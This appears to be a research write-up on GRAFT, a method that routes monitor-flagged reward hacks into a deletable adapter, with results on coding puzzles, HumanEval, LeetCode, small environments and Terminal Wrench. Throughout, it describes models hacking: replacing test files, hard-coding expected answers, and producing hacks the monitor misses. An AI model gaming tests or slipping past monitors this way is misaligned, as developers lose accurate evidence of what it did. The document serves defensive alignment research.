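An adapter can also bring out behaviour that a prompt cannot. In one set-up, the training answers were French text in a letter-shifting cipher, which the starting model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning to encode it. Riché and colleagues also looked for hidden triggers in three set-ups, where inoculation prompting left behind misbehaviour that depended on the prompt. The basic adapter added none of this misbehaviour, but the gated versions added some.

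Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT as a member of this family whose adapter learns during training instead of beforehand. This difference should matter most in reinforcement learning, where the developer may have no examples of a hack until the model produces one. However, Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter only in their fine-tuning experiment, and Riché and colleagues used no reinforcement learning.

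### Do the habits carry over to other coding tasks?

Ward and colleagues also tested the models from the puzzle experiment on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. They gave both sets an editable test file similar to the one in the puzzles. Performance on HumanEval is the share of problems solved, and on LeetCode it is the average share of hidden tests passed. The hacking rates for the other methods are the sums of the rates for each kind of hack:

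| Training on the puzzles | HumanEval hacks | HumanEval performance | LeetCode hacks | LeetCode performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, deployed model | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |
| GRAFT without routing | 3.0% | 72.5% | 24.5% | 29.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 61.1% | 24.8% | 26.3% |
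| Reward penalty | 7.4% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 25.5% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 19.0% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 44.6% | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| Anchor tasks only | 0.7% | 75.1% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

On LeetCode, GRAFT's model with both adapters mostly hard-coded the answers that the visible test expected. It could not have learned this hack from the puzzles, which have no hidden tests. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking to about the starting model's level, so the adapter had evidently learned something broader than how to replace a test file.

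The model in the last row trained only on hack-free LeetCode problems and did best on both sets, which is a reason for caution about the performance figures. The deployed GRAFT model had also trained on LeetCode problems, as anchor tasks, which may have helped it in this comparison. A developer with enough hack-free tasks of the right kind could train on those alone.

Ward and colleagues also tried five further prompt formats that differed more from the puzzles, and the hacking clearly carried over to only one. In that format, which showed the tests but did not allow edits, the model with both adapters hard-coded answers 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, its hacking rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's.

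### Six small tasks with a blind spot

The second experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a model small enough for many training runs. Each of its six environments combines a simple task with a rewarded hack that the monitor catches in only some forms:

| Task | Rewarded hack | Hacks the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repetitions with other words in between |
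| Add two numbers | Using *indeed*, *actually*, *exactly* or *quite* | Answers without *indeed* |
| Sort a list | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text between the numbers |
| Answer questions about objects | Using the same four words | Answers with only *indeed* |
| Answer questions about cities | Using the same four words | Answers without *indeed* |
| Answer questions from two personas | Using flattering words such as *lovely* | Answers without *beautiful* |

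In each environment, hacking earns no reward on half of the prompts, and the model can learn to tell these prompts from the rest. For example, the extra words earn reward only on questions about cities in the Americas.

Over three runs per environment, reward penalties and filtering out flagged answers both nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT's model with both adapters learned to hack but never learned to avoid the monitor. After the forget adapter was deleted, the model hacked less than models trained with any other method and was better at the tasks than the starting model.

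In these environments, GRAFT also penalised flagged answers in its anchor updates. This penalty was probably not needed to remove the hacks, because a version without anchor updates had a similarly low average rate of hacking. However, that version's task performance fell to near zero in two environments and below the starting model's in a third. A model that can barely answer a question has little chance to hack, so the comparison only partly separates the effect of the penalty from that of routing.

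Ward and colleagues also tried anchors without a penalty, taken only from prompts where hacking earns nothing. The deployed model did not hack even with 16 target answers for every anchor answer. With reward penalties, hacking persisted in five of the six environments even when half of all answers came from those prompts. But this version of GRAFT may have learned the tasks from the anchor answers, so the result is weaker evidence that routing preserves useful learning.

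The monitor in the main comparison catches every hack of the kinds it can detect. In another test, the researchers made it miss some of these at random, so it caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of them. GRAFT left less hacking than the penalty at all three rates, and often reduced hacking considerably even at 10%, but its task performance was often worse than the penalty's.

The conditions of these comparisons favour GRAFT. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties fail, and also adjusted the environments until ordinary training settled on detectable hacks. They say they did not choose the blind spots to improve GRAFT's results. Still, when the monitor can detect the hack that a model would learn anyway, the forget adapter gets many labelled examples.

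### Fine-tuning on recorded coding work

In the third experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Terminal Wrench, a dataset of multi-turn coding trajectories from more capable language models. Half of the training trajectories contained reward hacking. The researchers labelled a random 20% of these, or 10% of all the data. About 44% of the remaining trajectories contained hacks.

The researchers tested the finished models on 99 tasks whose grading had known weaknesses, allowing up to 64 turns per task. A second language model judged whether each solution was a hack. In one version of the test, a prompt told the model to pass the grading by a shortcut. The same prompt had produced the hacks in the dataset, but they had removed it from the training records.

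With this prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the 99 tasks. Oracle filtering, which uses perfect labels to remove every hack from the training data, left a hacking rate of roughly 30%, about the same as before fine-tuning. GRAFT matched oracle filtering's rate of correct solutions. A model with the same two adapters but no routing hacked on roughly 80% of tasks, so the reduction came from routing. Zero hacks in 99 tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, under the 90% interval that Ward and colleagues apply to single samples.

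Without the prompt, the results show little difference between most of the methods. Models hacked on fewer than roughly 5% of tasks under every method except two: training on all the data, and filtering out only the labelled hacks. Among the methods below that level, GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. The researchers trained each model only once, and the small number of tasks leaves large uncertainties.

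It may seem odd that GRAFT resisted the prompt better than a model that had never trained on a hack. The simple choice between a hack and an honest answer suggests a reason. If a share f of the unlabelled trajectories are hacks, the average push on the hack's score is

f · (1 − p) − (1 − f) · p = f − p

Here f is 0.44. If p starts at 0.05, the push is +0.39, towards hacking. But if the forget adapter has already raised p to 0.60, the push is −0.16, and the retain adapter learns to counteract the forget adapter. This resistance to hacking remains after the developer deletes the forget adapter. With perfectly filtered data, f is 0, so the push is −p, which is away from hacking but small for a model that rarely hacks to begin with.

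This explanation is incomplete. Under it, an inoculation adapter trained only on hacks should produce at least as much resistance, because it would raise p even further, yet GRAFT did better. The resistance is also a mixed benefit, since, as Ward and colleagues note, a model that refuses to hack when asked is failing to follow the user's instructions. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

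### Why the retain adapter may learn few undetected hacks

GRAFT never blocks undetected hacks from training the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why hacking rates are still low. Detected hacks may crowd out undetected ones, so that the model rarely tries the undetected ones. The forget adapter may make undetected hacks unsurprising, as an inoculation prompt does, or it may absorb most of what the model learns from them.

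Crowding out fits the arithmetic puzzles best. In reinforcement learning, a kind of answer becomes more common when it earns more than the model's average reward. If a model earns the full reward of 1 on 60% of puzzles, a successful undetected hack earns 0.4 more than average. Once honest answers and replaced tests together earn the reward on 95% of puzzles, the same hack earns only 0.05 more. A penalty on replaced tests removes this effect. Consistent with this, Ward and colleagues found that the model with both adapters replaced tests but did not take up the other two hacks.

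This result supports leaving the reward unchanged, but it doesn't test whether deleting the forget adapter can remove undetected hacks, because the model had learned hardly any. The protection also depends on the detected hack being about as easy and rewarding as the others. In these experiments the monitor detected the hack the model preferred by default, and Ward and colleagues report no run in which it detected only deleted number checks.

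Crowding out cannot explain the fine-tuning result, because the undetected hacks are already in the data. Nor can it explain those small environments in which the model with both adapters kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. Inoculation could explain both, but in reinforcement learning it works less simply than in fine-tuning. The model writes its own training answers, so raising the probability of a hack also produces more hacks to learn from. If hacks earn Δ more than honest answers, the average push on the hack's score, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, is

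p · (1 − p) · Δ

This equals about 0.01Δ when p is 0.01, rises to 0.25Δ when p is 0.5, and returns to about 0.01Δ when p is 0.99. Making a rare hack moderately likely therefore increases the total push towards it, although each hack changes the weights less. Inoculation protects the retain adapter only if the forget adapter makes the hack nearly certain before the retain adapter has learned much from it. This could happen in the small environments, where combined training often ends in very frequent hacking.

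The evidence for absorption is the weakest, since the gradients did not clearly separate the two adapters. GRAFT also outperformed a fixed inoculation adapter, but that could be because an adapter that keeps learning absorbs more of each update or because it makes more hacks unsurprising.

Riché and colleagues propose another possibility for their own method, which could also apply to GRAFT. What the deployed adapter still learns about the unwanted trait may depend on the frozen adapter and stop working without it. The model would then rarely hack when tested but might quickly relearn to hack, just as a network can quickly relearn a subject if some of its features survive ablation.

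### Where GRAFT fails

A model trained with GRAFT can end up producing only hacks. Ward and colleagues made the sorting task harder by removing an instruction about the output format, which had shown the model when hacking would not be rewarded. The only remaining clue was that the largest number came first in the list. The model copied the list unsorted on every kind of prompt. Because it never produced a correctly sorted list, training had no honest behaviour to reinforce, and masks could not help. A penalty did slightly better because it changed which answers the model tried.

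Deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful skills. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so the forget adapter may hold part of what the model learns about the task. In the four prompt formats where the forget adapter hardly increased hacking, deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. This loss brings no matching benefit, and the developer would not see it by testing only in the training environment.

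The method also fails when the forget adapter learns too little from the hacks the monitor catches about the hacks the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in three environments. GRAFT mostly still eliminated hacking in the questions about cities and those from personas, but in the addition task the deployed model hacked about 60% of the time.

The researchers attribute the good results to many hacks remaining detectable after the swap. The starting model's word use fits this explanation. In the addition task, 14.7% of its answers contained at least one rewarded word, but only 2.8% contained one without *indeed*. Most of its early hacks therefore contained *indeed*, which the original monitor detected but the swapped monitor did not. However, GRAFT worked in the object task, where the monitor also misses answers with only *indeed*, so the choice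 of words alone doesn't determine the outcome.

GRAFT may also need anchor tasks that are hard to find. It did well without them in the puzzle experiment, but Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would make them necessary there too. In the fine-tuning experiment, the anchors were a random 1% of the unlabelled data, and it was acceptable for them to contain some hacks. Reinforcement learning needs cleaner anchors, and the researchers suggest using easier tasks, for which people can verify that no hack is possible.

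Training may also take longer. In some of the small environments, the deployed model's hacking rate began to fall only after the reward had stopped rising. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would deploy a model that still hacked.

Because of these drawbacks, a penalty can be the better choice when the monitor is good or the task is hard to learn. A developer with several monitors could combine the two methods, using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. With a single monitor, a compromise is to penalise only the anchor answers, as in the small environments.

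### Conditions that remain untested

All the monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments follow simple programmed rules, such as checking for a word or a replaced test. Developers are more likely to use a language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be less regular. It might flag a hack in one answer but miss the same hack in another where the explanation is more persuasive. Ward and colleagues varied how many detectable hacks their monitor missed, but did not measure the effect of wrongly flagging honest answers, which leaves the retain adapter with fewer honest examples to learn from.

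They also mention a concurrent blog post that explores routing without labels by using steering vectors to initialise two LoRA adapters, so that one starts out closer to hacking than the other. GRAFT still depends on a monitor or a set of labelled hacks.

The fine-tuning experiment labelled hacks at random, so only the reinforcement learning experiments include a systematic blind spot. None of those experiments trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters.

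GRAFT also has not been tested with reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. In the puzzles and the small environments, the model writes only one answer. A long coding task may contain hours of legitimate work and a single hack near the end. Because GRAFT applies one label to the whole trajectory, flagging the hack would keep the retain adapter from learning from any of that work. If the hack were missed, the adapter would learn from it along with everything else.
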